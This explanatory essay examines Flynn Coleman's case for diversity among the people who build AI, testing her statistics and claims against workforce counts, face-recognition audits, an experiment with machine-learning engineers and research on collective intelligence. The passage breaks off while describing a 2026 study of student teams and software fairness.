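# Flynn Coleman on diversity and inclusion in who builds artificial intelligence

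## Coleman's argument about who builds AI

Flynn Coleman, an international human rights lawyer and writer, argues that too narrow a group of people is building artificial intelligence (AI), and that everyone else will live with the results. According to her website biography, she holds law degrees from the University of California, Berkeley, and the London School of Economics, and has worked with the United Nations and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried war crimes from the Balkan conflicts of the 1990s. Her interest in technology grew out of her human rights work. The Chautauquan Daily's *Author, international human rights attorney Flynn Coleman discusses making AI more empathetic* (2020) reported that in 2001 she worked with the Genocide Prevention Center, which used satellite images to look for mass graves. In a podcast interview, Getting Smart's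 *Flynn Coleman on a Human Algorithm*, she recalled that the team had to negotiate with the Russians for access to satellites and then hope for a cloudless day. Even when the images were clear, the people in the graves were already dead. She wanted technology that could prevent atrocities as well as document them, which led her to AI. She then spent about two years writing *A Human Algorithm: How Artificial Intelligence Is Redefining Who We Are* (2019).

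The book's main thesis is that rules for AI will not be enough, and that people must also give the machines values. Coleman summarized the argument in a 2019 article for The Next Web, *We can't just regulate — we must teach our AIs values*, where she wrote that standards for AI "will not be sufficient to protect us from what's coming". Her reasons come from the history of human rights law. Governments have written admirable declarations and then failed to enforce them. Societies have slid backwards after winning rights, as the United States did when segregation followed emancipation. And the people who drafted the human rights documents of the atomic age did not foresee machines that would do people's thinking for them. She also suspects that politicians who cannot agree on how to restrain developers might still agree on which values a machine should have, and that this would lead to better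 policy. In another interview, Seattle24x7's *A Human Algorithm*, she said that a person can break a rule or keep it for a bad reason, whereas someone who acts on values considers the reason for the rule and decides whether it should be followed.

In The Chautauquan Daily's *International human rights attorney Flynn Coleman to alleviate AI, technology fears* (2020), a preview of a lecture, Coleman called for laws and oversight alongside the teaching of values. She concedes that nobody yet knows whether machines can acquire values. If they can, she asks in The Next Web, "whose conscience should it be?"

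Coleman holds that what people mean by "values" depends on culture, belief and experience, but also that people on opposite political sides cherish much the same values underneath. This creates a difficulty for her case for diversity. If people do share the same values, any conscientious team could build them in, and the make-up of the team would matter less. If values vary, the make-up of the team matters a great deal, but the worldwide agreement she hopes for becomes much harder to reach. In most of her writing about diversity, she assumes that values vary.

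### How bias gets into a system

Coleman told The Chautauquan Daily that algorithms are "already racist, sexist, incredibly prejudiced". This is usually called algorithmic bias, which means systematic error or unfair treatment by an automated system that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. The following example of how it can arise is not Coleman's. Suppose a company wants a model that sorts job applications and passes the most promising ones to a manager.

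Someone first has to decide what "promising" means. If the company defines it as "likely to work for five years without a break", the model will give lower scores to people who take time off to have children or recover from an illness, however good the data are.

The developers then need training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour. The obvious source is the company's last ten years of applications. If the company mostly hired men from a handful of universities, the model will learn to favour whatever those men's applications have in common. Deleting the applicant's gender only partly solves the problem, because the name of a women's college or a gap in a CV can also suggest it.

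Each past example also needs a label that records whether the person turned out to be a good hire. Managers' performance ratings would be a natural choice, but if managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, the model will reproduce the managers' opinion as if it measured performance.

Finally, the developers test the model, say on 1,000 old applications, 900 from men and 100 from women. It misjudges 45 of the men and 30 of the women. Overall it is right 92.5 per cent of the time, but its error rate is 5 per cent for men and 30 per cent for women. Testers will find this gap only if they think to check the results for men and women separately.

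Developers and executives control the goal and the testing, but they have much less control over the record they start from. The labels come from managers the developers may never have met, and the data comes from a decade of other people's decisions. A more varied team would start from the same record, though someone on it might be more likely to ask about the career gap or break down the total. Coleman tends to attribute the whole problem to the makers. She told Seattle24x7 that technology has no bias at birth but "inherits it from those who code, program and design it". In the hiring case, this is true of the goal and the testing but only partly true of the data and the labels, which carry other people's prejudices that the makers either notice or miss.

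### Claims that evidence can refute

Coleman objects to what she calls homogeneity, meaning that the people who build and fund AI are alike in gender, race, schooling, class and outlook. She gives at least six reasons and often runs them together. It helps to separate them, because evidence could disprove her claims about how teams and machines behave but can't settle her claims about what people owe one another.

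Coleman's most direct factual claim is that builders pass on their prejudices. In an extract from her book, published in the science magazine Nautilus, she warns that if the people who build AI remain homogeneous, they will write "a predictable set of prejudices" into machines. Calling the prejudices predictable makes this a strong claim. If she is right, teams with different make-ups, given the same task and data, should produce systems with different faults, and someone who knew the team should be able to guess the faults in advance.

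Coleman also makes a milder claim, that builders overlook what they have not lived through. "[E]ven programmers with good intentions can miss the obvious", she writes in another extract, The Irish Times' *AI*. Her examples include the female voices of early voice assistants and a photo-labelling failure at Google. Developers need not be prejudiced to do this. Those who built the hiring model may never have had a gap in their own careers. Coleman applies the point to herself too, saying on Getting Smart that being a human rights lawyer does not give her the experience of people who face kinds of discrimination she has not faced.

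This is easier to believe than the claim about inherited prejudice, but it gives weaker support to her conclusion about staffing. An all-male team could catch the fault in the hiring model with a checklist, a varied group of paid outside testers, or an audit, which tests a finished system by comparing its results across groups. Coleman's conclusion that the team itself must change depends on insiders catching problems that these measures miss, or catching them early enough to save trouble later. They may well do so, particularly with the choice of goal, which a company usually makes before there is anything to audit.

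She also claims that varied teams think better. She uses the term collective intelligence for a group's ability to solve problems together, as distinct from the abilities of its members. Citing Thomas W. Malone's book *Superminds*, she argues in Nautilus that groups, not isolated geniuses, are behind almost all human achievement, and that AI therefore needs "not only smart individuals but also smart teams". In the lecture that The Chautauquan Daily covered, she added that experts can be poor forecasters because they are confined to their own fields and invested in being right, and that beginners often notice what specialists cannot.

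Demographic diversity is variety in traits such as gender, race, age, disability and class. Viewpoint diversity is variety in opinions, disciplines and ways of solving problems, and it may or may not follow from demographic diversity. Coleman describes technology investors as alike "along racial, gender, and cognitive lines", as if these went together. To some extent they probably do, since people's experience shapes what they notice. But two engineers of different races who took the same degree in the same department may approach a problem in the same way, and proof that adding a linguist improves a team of programmers would not prove that adding a second woman does. On Getting Smart, Coleman explicitly called for cognitive diversity, arguing that many AI tools come from people who attended the same two schools. The similar statistic in the Nautilus extract covers venture capital executives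 from Harvard and Stanford, not engineers.

Her main example has the same ambiguity. Coleman opens the Nautilus extract with Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who translated a French article about the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but could not build. (Coleman credits the article to Babbage, but the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea wrote it.) Lovelace added extensive notes, including a method for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, an important sequence in mathematics, on the machine. This method later earned her the title of first computer programmer. She also realised that a machine which could handle symbols might make music and pictures as well as do sums. Coleman explains this by saying that Lovelace had an education but was "unshackled by conventional training".

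Lovelace's story works well as an account of exclusion. She signed with her initials because, Coleman writes, people of her time did not think of women as proper authors, and the *New York Times* did not give her an obituary until 2018. But the story is weak evidence that varied teams think better, because one success cannot show how outsiders do on average. It is also unclear which of her differences mattered. Her unconventional training may have shaped her viewpoint, but her sex explains why she got so little credit much better than it explains why she saw further than Babbage. She was also hardly an outsider by class. Her father was Lord Byron, and Coleman's own notes mention her excellent tutors, among them the scientist Mary Somerville.

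Coleman's last factual claim is about why homogeneity persists. She writes in Nautilus that investors who resemble one another are "highly prone to funding people who look and think like them". Training programmes that admit only people already in the circle have a similar effect, as do office cultures that drive trained women out of the field. The pattern therefore repeats, and there is no reason to expect it to fade with time. Coleman supports this with workforce figures, and she dismisses as a myth the pipeline explanation, the view that firms hire few people from some groups because few of them are trained for the work. She probably did not need to go that far, since biased hiring and a shortage of trained candidates can coexist. In the same extract, she also wants more people from underrepresented groups to study science and engineering, which would be odd if supply were no part of the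 problem. Her other factual claims could hold even if her account of why homogeneity persists is wrong, because it doesn't bear on whether homogeneous teams make worse AI, but the remedy would then need to be applied elsewhere.

### Claims about fairness

One of Coleman's reasons seems to combine a factual claim with a moral one. She writes in The Irish Times that without a group that represents humanity, people will not be able to teach machines "who, what and why we are". As a factual claim, this means that an unrepresentative team will produce a system with a patchy or false picture of people, which could be tested. However, a machine-learning system takes much of its picture from training data, which may come from millions of people outside the company, so the makeup of the data could matter more than the makeup of the team. Coleman also seems to mean that a small group of similar people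 has no right to define humanity for everyone else, even if its definition is right. That concern underlies the question "whose conscience should it be?", and a good test score would not resolve it.

Coleman's remaining claim is about fairness alone. She told The Chautauquan Daily that everyone should have "a voice and a say" in the future of technology because technology affects everyone. She wants the most marginalised people at the centre, on the principle that those closest to a problem should be closest to its solution, and she called it dangerous to build the future without a democratic process. On this view, even if a team of people from similar backgrounds built a hiring model with no measurable bias, applicants would still have a complaint, because nobody asked them whether a model should sort their applications or what it should look for.

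Even someone who accepts all of that could doubt that it is an argument about hiring. Disabled people did not choose a disabled designer at a technology company and cannot remove her, and her employer can overrule her. If the aim is to give people a say, public consultation or legislation looks more direct than changing the staff. Coleman does not rely on staffing alone. The Chautauquan Daily reported that, in answer to a question after her lecture, she asked for inclusion at "every echelon of leadership", from school boards to local government. On Getting Smart she went further and said that her hopes for AI are impossible under present economic and political systems, because people who build tools only for profit cannot also attend to the common good. This is quite a large concession, because it implies that a diverse team inside an unreformed company might change little.

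### Whom she would include, and how soon

Coleman argues that many kinds of people are missing from AI development. In The Irish Times she asks for variety in gender, sexuality, race, class, religion, culture, age, ability and viewpoint. She also wants anthropologists, sociologists, ethicists, activists and human rights advocates to join the discussion. In the Nautilus extract she adds linguists, biologists, child psychologists, zoologists and "skilled empaths". She wants other disciplines involved partly because, she says, most leaders in AI have had almost no training in the ethics of what they make.

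Coleman does not rank these groups, and a team of ten could not include them all. Her separate claims suggest a way to choose among them, though she does not spell it out. A linguist would be included because her knowledge improves the team's thinking. A wheelchair user would test a delivery robot because he will notice what the designers overlooked. Members of a religious minority may have no special insight into an algorithm and still deserve a say in it. These people could need different roles, only some of which are jobs at a technology company.

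Coleman thinks such a group should be united by moral imagination, which means actively seeking what is good and solving problems creatively and equitably when designing technology. In The Irish Times she calls it a virtue and equates it with universal design, the practice of designing for everyone from the start. She contrasts it with Mary Shelley's Dr Frankenstein, who worked alone, and wonders how the novel might have ended if he had consulted his colleagues and friends. However, moral imagination is a quality of character, so a team of similar people might have it while a varied team lacked it. Coleman's position is more plausible if variety helps designers act on their moral imagination, because a designer who wants to treat everyone fairly still has to find out what fair treatment would involve for people unlike herself.

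She also thinks that time is short. "[O]ur chance to include diverse voices has a limited horizon", she writes in Nautilus, because machines that teach themselves will determine more and more of what happens to people. She compares AI with climate change, where it took decades to get as far as the Paris agreement, and says AI won't allow that much time. She gives no date, so the warning is hard to test. The extract also describes a few large companies buying up smaller ones and gathering the talent into secretive organisations, which could equally end the chance to include diverse voices. The urgency is a problem for part of her own programme, because changes to what schoolchildren learn take ten or twenty years to reach the workforce. If time is as short as she fears, those reforms will come too late to shape the systems that worry her, and quicker measures deserve most of the effort.

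A restatement of the diversity argument by Coleman from 2022 or later is hard to find. The later writing listed on Flynn Coleman's website is mostly on other subjects, including Ukrainian culture in wartime, digital evidence of war crimes and the Webb Space Telescope. She has continued to discuss the book, for instance on a podcast about the meaning of intelligence, The Art & Science of Learning's *What is the "I" in AI?* (2022), and at an online event on AI, human rights and democracy, Columbia University's *NECR Webinar* (2024). In the closest essay to a sequel, *The Age of Atomization*, Coleman (2023) argues that digital life is isolating people from one another and that generative AI will make this worse. She blames a "small cadre" of technology and media executives, but her complaint is now that they profit from people's attention, and she does not mention who works on their teams.

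## Counts of who builds and funds AI

Coleman supports her charge of homogeneity with many statistics, mostly from 2018 or a little before. Three concern women in AI. She writes in Nautilus that women are 22 per cent of AI professionals worldwide, 12 per cent of leading machine-learning researchers and 10 per cent of the people working on "machine intelligence" at Google. These figures come from three unrelated methods, which partly explains why they differ, though together they can look like measurements of one population taken closer and closer to its centre.

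### Where the figures on women come from

The 22 per cent comes from the World Economic Forum's *Assessing Gender Gaps in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a chapter of its annual report on gender gaps. LinkedIn supplied the data by counting members who listed AI skills on their profiles. These skills ranged from deep learning to familiarity with a particular software tool, so the count included teachers and data analysts as well as engineers. About 40 per cent of those counted worked in software and IT services and 19 per cent in education. In *Discriminating Systems*, a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) objected that LinkedIn's members may not represent the world's AI workers and may misdescribe their own skills. LinkedIn also inferred gender from first names, which is especially unreliable across many languages.

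The 12 per cent figure is the share of women among contributors to three major machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Wired magazine and the software company Element AI made the count, according to *AI's Gender Imbalance*, a summary of research on women in the field. The following year, Element AI reviewed 21 conferences and put the share at 18 per cent. The increase is poor evidence of progress because the second review covered many more conferences.

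Wired based the 10 per cent figure on Google's own website. The same method gave 15 per cent for AI researchers at Facebook, now Meta. Both companies said the true shares were higher, but neither gave figures.

However, some of the difference between the figures is real. According to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2020), women made up 22.7 per cent of registrants for that year's conference and 12.8 per cent of its speakers. These figures nearly match Coleman's 22 and 12 per cent, and both come from a single event. The share of women is roughly half as large among people who present AI research as among those who follow it. Coleman's argument is about who shapes the technology, so the lower figure suits it better, although many conference speakers are academics who never work on a product.

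### Newer counts

LinkedIn is still the main source. WomenTech Network, which collects statistics on women in technology, gives LinkedIn's recent worldwide figure. Carrier Management (2026) and Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) report on a LinkedIn study of AI jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, instead uses a database of people outside China who have produced AI papers, datasets or models.

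| Coleman's figure for women | Whom it counts | Nearest recent figure | Source of recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% of AI professionals | LinkedIn members worldwide who list AI skills | 30.5% in 2024 | WomenTech Network |
| 12% of leading researchers | Contributors to three conferences | 27.7% of US AI authors and inventors in 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| 10% of Google's machine-intelligence staff | People on Google's website | 27% of AI roles at AI companies | Carrier Management |
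| | | 18% of US hires as "member of technical staff" in 2025 | Axios |

Only the figures in the top row are roughly comparable, and they show a clear rise. The World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025) likewise found, from LinkedIn data, that the gender gap in AI talent had narrowed in 74 of 75 economies since 2018. The even bigger rise in the second row is an illusion. Stanford HAI found that the ratio of men to women among authors and inventors had stayed flat in almost every country since 2010, so the same counting method would probably have given a similar figure in 2018.

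Both trends can be true because they describe different people. Anyone can add an AI skill to a LinkedIn profile, and the World Economic Forum notes that more women have been acquiring such skills as generative AI changes their jobs. The Stanford figures count only people who have produced something. More women now work with AI, but their share of the people who create it has hardly changed. Coleman's complaint is about the creators, and her description of them is still largely accurate.

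Hiring data also show a split between jobs within the industry. "Member of technical staff" is a common title at AI laboratories for people who combine research with engineering. The median advertised salary for these jobs is $223,000, and 82 per cent of new American hires in 2025 were men. Data annotators, who label examples for models to learn from, have a median salary of $51,000, and about half of them are women. A company that employed both groups in equal numbers could report a respectable overall share of women while men still made most of the design decisions. Women with AI backgrounds hold 13 per cent of executive posts in the AI industry, compared with about 19 per cent in other sectors.

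### Six people at a conference

Coleman's starkest figure comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-founded the group Black in AI. Gebru counted six Black people at the 2016 NeurIPS conference, which Coleman says about 8,500 people attended. In MIT Technology Review's *We're in a diversity crisis* (2018), Gebru recalled hearing someone at the conference give the 8,500 as an estimate. NeurIPS puts its 2016 attendance at 5,231, and attendance did not pass 8,500 until 2018. Synced's *A Statistical Tour of NIPS 2017* (2017) implies about 6,000 for 2016. Black in AI now uses 5,500 on its website and says that Gebru was one of the six.

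Using the recorded attendance raises the share from about one person in 1,400 to about one in 870. Gebru can't have seen everyone at an event of that size, so the real number may well have been higher than six. Coleman's point still clearly holds after the correction, since even 1 per cent would have been 52 Black attendees.

### Company staff and investors

Coleman also reports that in 2018 Google's workforce was 2.5 per cent Black and 3.6 per cent Latino, and that Facebook's was 4 per cent Black and 5 per cent Hispanic. These figures include salespeople and lawyers as well as engineers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI teams. They look low even for the industry. A footnote in Nautilus cites US government figures in which Black workers held 7.4 per cent of high-tech jobs and Hispanic workers 8 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent each across private industry. The companies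 also had some control over what their figures covered. West and colleagues mention a researcher who found that Google's diversity report covered only 80 per cent of its full-time staff.

Company figures have become harder to update since Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped publishing their annual diversity reports in 2025. Earlier that year, in January, Meta told staff it was ending its diversity programmes, citing a changing legal and policy landscape in the United States. In February, Google dropped its hiring targets for underrepresented groups and told employees that, as a federal contractor, it was reviewing its programmes in light of recent court decisions and executive orders. American employers also gave the government a breakdown of their staff by race, gender and job type, which was harder to manipulate than a company's own report, but West and colleagues noted in 2019 that employers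 rarely made it public.

Coleman writes that venture capital firms are 70 per cent white, 3 per cent Black and 18 per cent women, and that 40 per cent of leading executives went to Harvard or Stanford. Her references include a 2018 essay by Richard Kerby on where investors went to school. Her figures describe venture capital in general, so they don't show who backs AI companies. They also can't show whether investors favour founders like themselves, because that would require comparing the founders who got money with those who asked for it.

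Venture capitalists also provide only part of the money for AI. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) puts corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025. It also reports that Chinese state funds invested an estimated $912 billion in AI and other industries between 2000 and 2023. Coleman's investor figures therefore leave out the company boards and Chinese officials who control a good deal of the money.

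### Is the pipeline problem a myth?

Coleman calls the pipeline problem a myth and blames unconscious bias instead. But she also points out that women earn a smaller share of computer science degrees than they did almost thirty years earlier, which is a pipeline problem by any ordinary definition. West and colleagues report that women in the United States fell from 37 per cent of computer science majors in 1984 to 18 per cent in 2015. Black women's share of engineering degrees also fell, by 11 per cent between 2000 and 2015.

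A shortage of trained women could explain roughly 30 of the 40 percentage points between parity and the 10 per cent share of women reported for Google's research staff. Women received about 20 per cent of AI-related doctorates in the late 2010s, so a company that recruited only from that group, without bias, would have a research staff that was about 20 per cent women. The other ten points need a different explanation. This split is approximate, because not every AI researcher has a doctorate and Google said its share was higher than 10 per cent. It also depends on the recruiting pool. Coleman told Seattle24x7 that 70 per cent of computer science majors at Stanford are male, so a company that recruited there would have a larger share of women to choose from than in the national figures.

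People leaving the field could account for much of the remainder. West and colleagues cite research that almost half the women who enter technology eventually leave, more than double the rate for men. If half the women and a quarter of the men left a team of 20 women and 80 men, women's share would drop from 20 to 14 per cent without any biased hiring decisions. The causes West and colleagues list include harassment, unequal pay and exclusion, much of which is hard to describe as unconscious.

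The evidence on hiring is mixed. Universities hired women into about 20 per cent of new AI faculty posts, which matches their share of doctorates. In industry, according to the WomenTech Network, women made up 34.3 per cent of American AI professionals on LinkedIn in 2025, but only 26 per cent of new hires into AI roles. The gap could reflect bias, but it could also reflect differences in skills or in who applied. The two figures don't cover the same kinds of job, and the World Economic Forum found in 2018 that women were less likely than men to list deep learning or neural networks as skills.

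In the same 2018 data, women were about 18 per cent of the people with AI skills in software and IT services, and still only about 24 per cent in education, where women outnumber men overall. This suggests that something had reduced their numbers well before they joined a particular employer, so the office culture of technology companies is unlikely to be the only cause.

However, that something may itself be bias. A student who hears what the industry is like may choose another subject and then be counted as part of a shortage of supply. West and colleagues argue that a focus on the pipeline does not address the workplace problems that make people leave AI or avoid it. Some trained people also seem to have been missing from the field's conferences for reasons other than a shortage of supply. The Gradient's *The Far-Reaching Impact of Dr. Timnit Gebru* says that Black attendance at NeurIPS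 went from 6 to 500 in a year, after Gebru and others founded Black in AI. Both numbers are probably imprecise, but no university can train hundreds of researchers in a year, so most of the newcomers must already have been working or studying somewhere.

Coleman's claim that there is no shortage of graduates is wrong for women in computing. It would also draw reformers' attention away from schools and universities, where the largest losses of women seem to occur. A weaker claim, that a shortage doesn't excuse employers, would have been well supported.

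### Where AI researchers work

The picture is different again for national origin. Stanford HAI counted about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The count leaves out China, which produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and 30 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. A laboratory in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco might both be 80 per cent male, yet their staff could disagree deeply about privacy, religion or the authority of the state. Coleman's statistics barely cover these differences. The footnote on high-tech jobs also complicates her account of race, because Asian Americans held 14 per cent of those jobs but 5.8 per cent of all private-industry jobs.

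This variety has limits. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models, and none of the 21 countries in Stanford's breakdown of authors and inventors is in Africa. Visa problems also keep some people out, whatever their training. According to The Gradient, more than half of Black in AI's speakers could not get visas for the 2018 conference in Canada. American AI teams may also be becoming less international. Lynch reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Country totals can't show how much this has changed American teams, because they record where people work, not where they grew up.

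### Work that AI does itself

These figures cover only people, but AI systems can now do some of the building. Lynch reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20 per cent in 2025 to 77.3 per cent in 2026. She also notes that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. Companies that hire fewer beginners have fewer chances to change the make-up of their staff.

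As AI writes more of the code, staff counts become a worse measure of who makes the product. If builders pass on their prejudices through the details of what they write, one model's biases may matter more than any engineer's. Every team that uses the model would share those biases, and a workforce survey would not detect that homogeneity. But people still choose the goals, decide what counts as success and approve the results. If a few supervisors come to direct work that once took a large department, each will have more influence over the finished system, and the make-up of that group will matter more than the company's overall percentages.

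## Studies of whether the makers' identity changes the system

Head counts show that a fairly narrow group builds AI, but they can't show that a different group, given the same task and data, would have built something different. Coleman supports the second claim mainly with examples, the best known of which is Google Photos. In The Irish Times she recalls that in 2015 a man reported that Google's software had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. She objects that Google's "fix" was to stop labelling gorillas at all, when it should have found a better way to label every kind of living being.

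The mistake may have occurred because the training photographs included too few dark-skinned people, or because the testers never compared results by skin colour. A Black engineer might have caught it by trying the software on family photographs, but so might a white tester with a list of the worst possible photo labels. Nobody knows what a different team would have released from the same data. The repair is slightly better evidence of the makers' influence, because people chose it rather than the software learning it from photographs. But a company more concerned with avoiding a second scandal than with identifying gorillas might have blocked the label regardless of who worked there.

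Coleman's example of voice assistants is better suited to her argument. She notes that Siri, Cortana and Alexa had female voices while IBM's "more powerful" Watson had a male one. Biased training data cannot explain this, because somebody at each company chose the voice. But if they chose it because customers preferred it, much of the prejudice came from the customers. Her counter-example is Pegg, a gender-neutral assistant made by Sage. Pegg shows that designers can avoid the stereotype, but Coleman does not say who designed it, so it is not evidence that avoiding the stereotype takes a diverse team.

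### Audits of face software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured error rates rather than relying on single cases. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, made by the American companies Microsoft and IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

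| Error rate in 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The European photographs tended to be sharper, which could have exaggerated the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed South Africa separately, where the pictures were consistent and the members' skin types varied. They found much the same pattern.

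Buolamwini and Gebru are both Black women, and they looked for a fault that the companies had either missed or left uncorrected. This fits Coleman's milder claim, that builders overlook what they have not experienced. The usual test sets made the fault easy to overlook. One of them, which the US government had designed to be geographically varied, contained 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4 per cent) were darker-skinned women. However, Buolamwini and Gebru found the fault from outside the development teams, using publicly available versions of the programs, so their success is also an argument for outside audits.

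The audit cannot show that the teams' composition caused the errors. The companies did not disclose their training data, and the researchers had no information about who built the programs. The results also do not follow the pattern one would expect if developers simply built systems that worked best for people like themselves. Face++ made fewer mistakes on darker men than on lighter women, though its staff probably included few African men. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++ because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each did better on their own populations, but they could not properly test this because none of the six parliaments was in Asia.

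Later evidence suggests that where a system is developed matters. In 2019 NIST, the US government's standards agency, studied programs that decide whether two photographs show the same person, and found that the accuracy of most varied between demographic groups. Many produced more false matches for Asian faces than for white ones, but some programs from Asian developers did not. Training on local photographs could explain this without any difference in the developers' attitudes, and NIST did not claim to have found the cause. NIST still publishes comparisons in *FRTE Demographics*, a table last updated in March 2025 that separates false matches from missed matches. Missed matches depend heavily on picture quality, so some of the inequality comes from cameras and lighting.

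Some of the harm comes from the people who use the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests after false matches in the United States as of March 2026. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more varied development team might have prevented the false match, but it could not have made the police check the footage.

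### An experiment with 400 engineers

The most direct test of Coleman's claim about inherited prejudice is a field experiment. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores from the sort of personal details found on a job application. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each program then made predictions for 20,000 new people. The researchers also had the programs score pairs of applicants identical except for gender, which showed directly whether a program treated men and women differently.

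The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received representative training data. Another received data with a realistic sampling problem, which Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's preregistered plan (2019) describes as a bias against women. The third group got the same flawed data with a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the fourth also got a jargon-free guide to correcting such samples.

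Most of the numbers are consistent. At 20,000 predictions per engineer, the total of 8.2 million implies 410 engineers, somewhat fewer than the 464 planned. But the researchers say their 60 freelancers were 20 per cent of the subjects, and 60 out of 400 is 15 per cent. The other subjects were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as graded homework.

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who received good data also unexpectedly worked harder, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the improvement. The study found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with less implicit bias, as measured by a psychological test about gender and careers, wrote less biased code. These results do not fit well with Coleman's remark to Seattle24x7 that technology inherits its makers' bias.

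This experiment is strong evidence about the effect of data, because the engineers were randomly assigned the data they used. It is weaker evidence about the effect of identity, since nobody can assign that at random. The women on the course may have differed from the men in experience or skill, which could have hidden an effect of gender. About 29 per cent of the engineers (roughly 116) were women and half were East Asian, but only 5 per cent (about 20) were Black or Latino, and they were spread across four groups. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate difference between Black and white engineers.

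The experiment also left out much of what builders do. The researchers had already chosen the goal, which was to predict a real test score rather than a manager's opinion. Cowgill's engineers didn't have to decide what makes an applicant promising, as the builders of a hiring model would, and they had no colleagues to persuade. The result is strong evidence against the idea that prejudice gets into code while an engineer fits a model, but it doesn't show that the choice of engineers is unimportant at earlier stages.

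The cheaper alternatives to changing the staff had mixed results. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most engineers did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

Readers can easily mistake these findings for the ones they expect. VentureBeat, for example, originally reported that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected the headline and the text.

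### Why two different engineers can beat ten similar ones

One result from Cowgill and colleagues does favour mixed teams. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially those of the same gender, tended to make similar errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's, even though the women's programs were no less biased than the men's.

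To see why, consider two hypothetical models that each have an error variance of 100, a measure of how widely their errors scatter. The variance of their average is 50 × (1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. If the engineers are alike and the errors correlate at 0.8, the variance of the average is 90. If the engineers are less alike and the correlation is 0.4, it is 70. Adding more engineers of the same kind helps less, because averaging ten such models whose errors all correlate at 0.8 lowers the variance only to 82.

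Now suppose both engineers used the same flawed data, so both models score women 5 points too low. Their average is also 5 points too low for women, because averaging removes errors that point in different directions but not errors that every model shares. A mixed team could therefore be more accurate overall but just as unfair to women, which is a serious limitation for Coleman, whose main worry is prejudice.

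The gain also depends on people working separately and then combining their results. Most teams build one system together, and an early decision by the team's leader can lead everyone to make similar errors. Differences in engineers' training or methods might vary the errors as much as demographic diversity does.

### Do varied groups think better?

Coleman's appeal to collective intelligence in Nautilus is about people who think together, whereas averaging involves no conversation. Thomas Malone, whom she cites, helped run the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). Its 699 participants worked in groups of two to five on tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and the members'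 individual intelligence only weakly predicted a group's overall performance. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions and took more equal turns to speak. Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher at reading emotions.

This is only partly a finding about diversity, because if more women make a group better, an all-female group should do at least as well as a mixed one. The experiment also suggests that a company could get much of the benefit by selecting people who read others well and by stopping anyone from dominating meetings.

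Other researchers have had trouble repeating it. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, with no benefit from turn-taking or from having more women. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They confirmed the general factor and its link with the proportion of women, and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skill. Their sample is much larger, but Woolley and Malone were among the authors, so it isn't an independent check.

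Research on working teams addresses diversity more directly, and the effects are tiny. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined results from 615 reports in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*. Demographic, job-related and cognitive diversity all had positive average correlations with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1, so each kind of diversity accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between teams. The link was somewhat stronger for complex or creative work, which probably describes AI development. Coleman is right about the direction of the effect, but a company that diversified its teams only to improve their performance would usually be disappointed. Cognitive diversity, which she treats as especially valuable, was not much more strongly correlated with performance than demographic diversity.

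### Teams that discuss fairness

Even a team that performs well can build a system that discriminates. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied fairness itself, at the stage that Cowgill's experiment left out. They asked 27 pairs of software students to decide which features an AI system for approving loans should have. Of the 24 proposed features, eight promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One of the features that threatened fairness would have singled out applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

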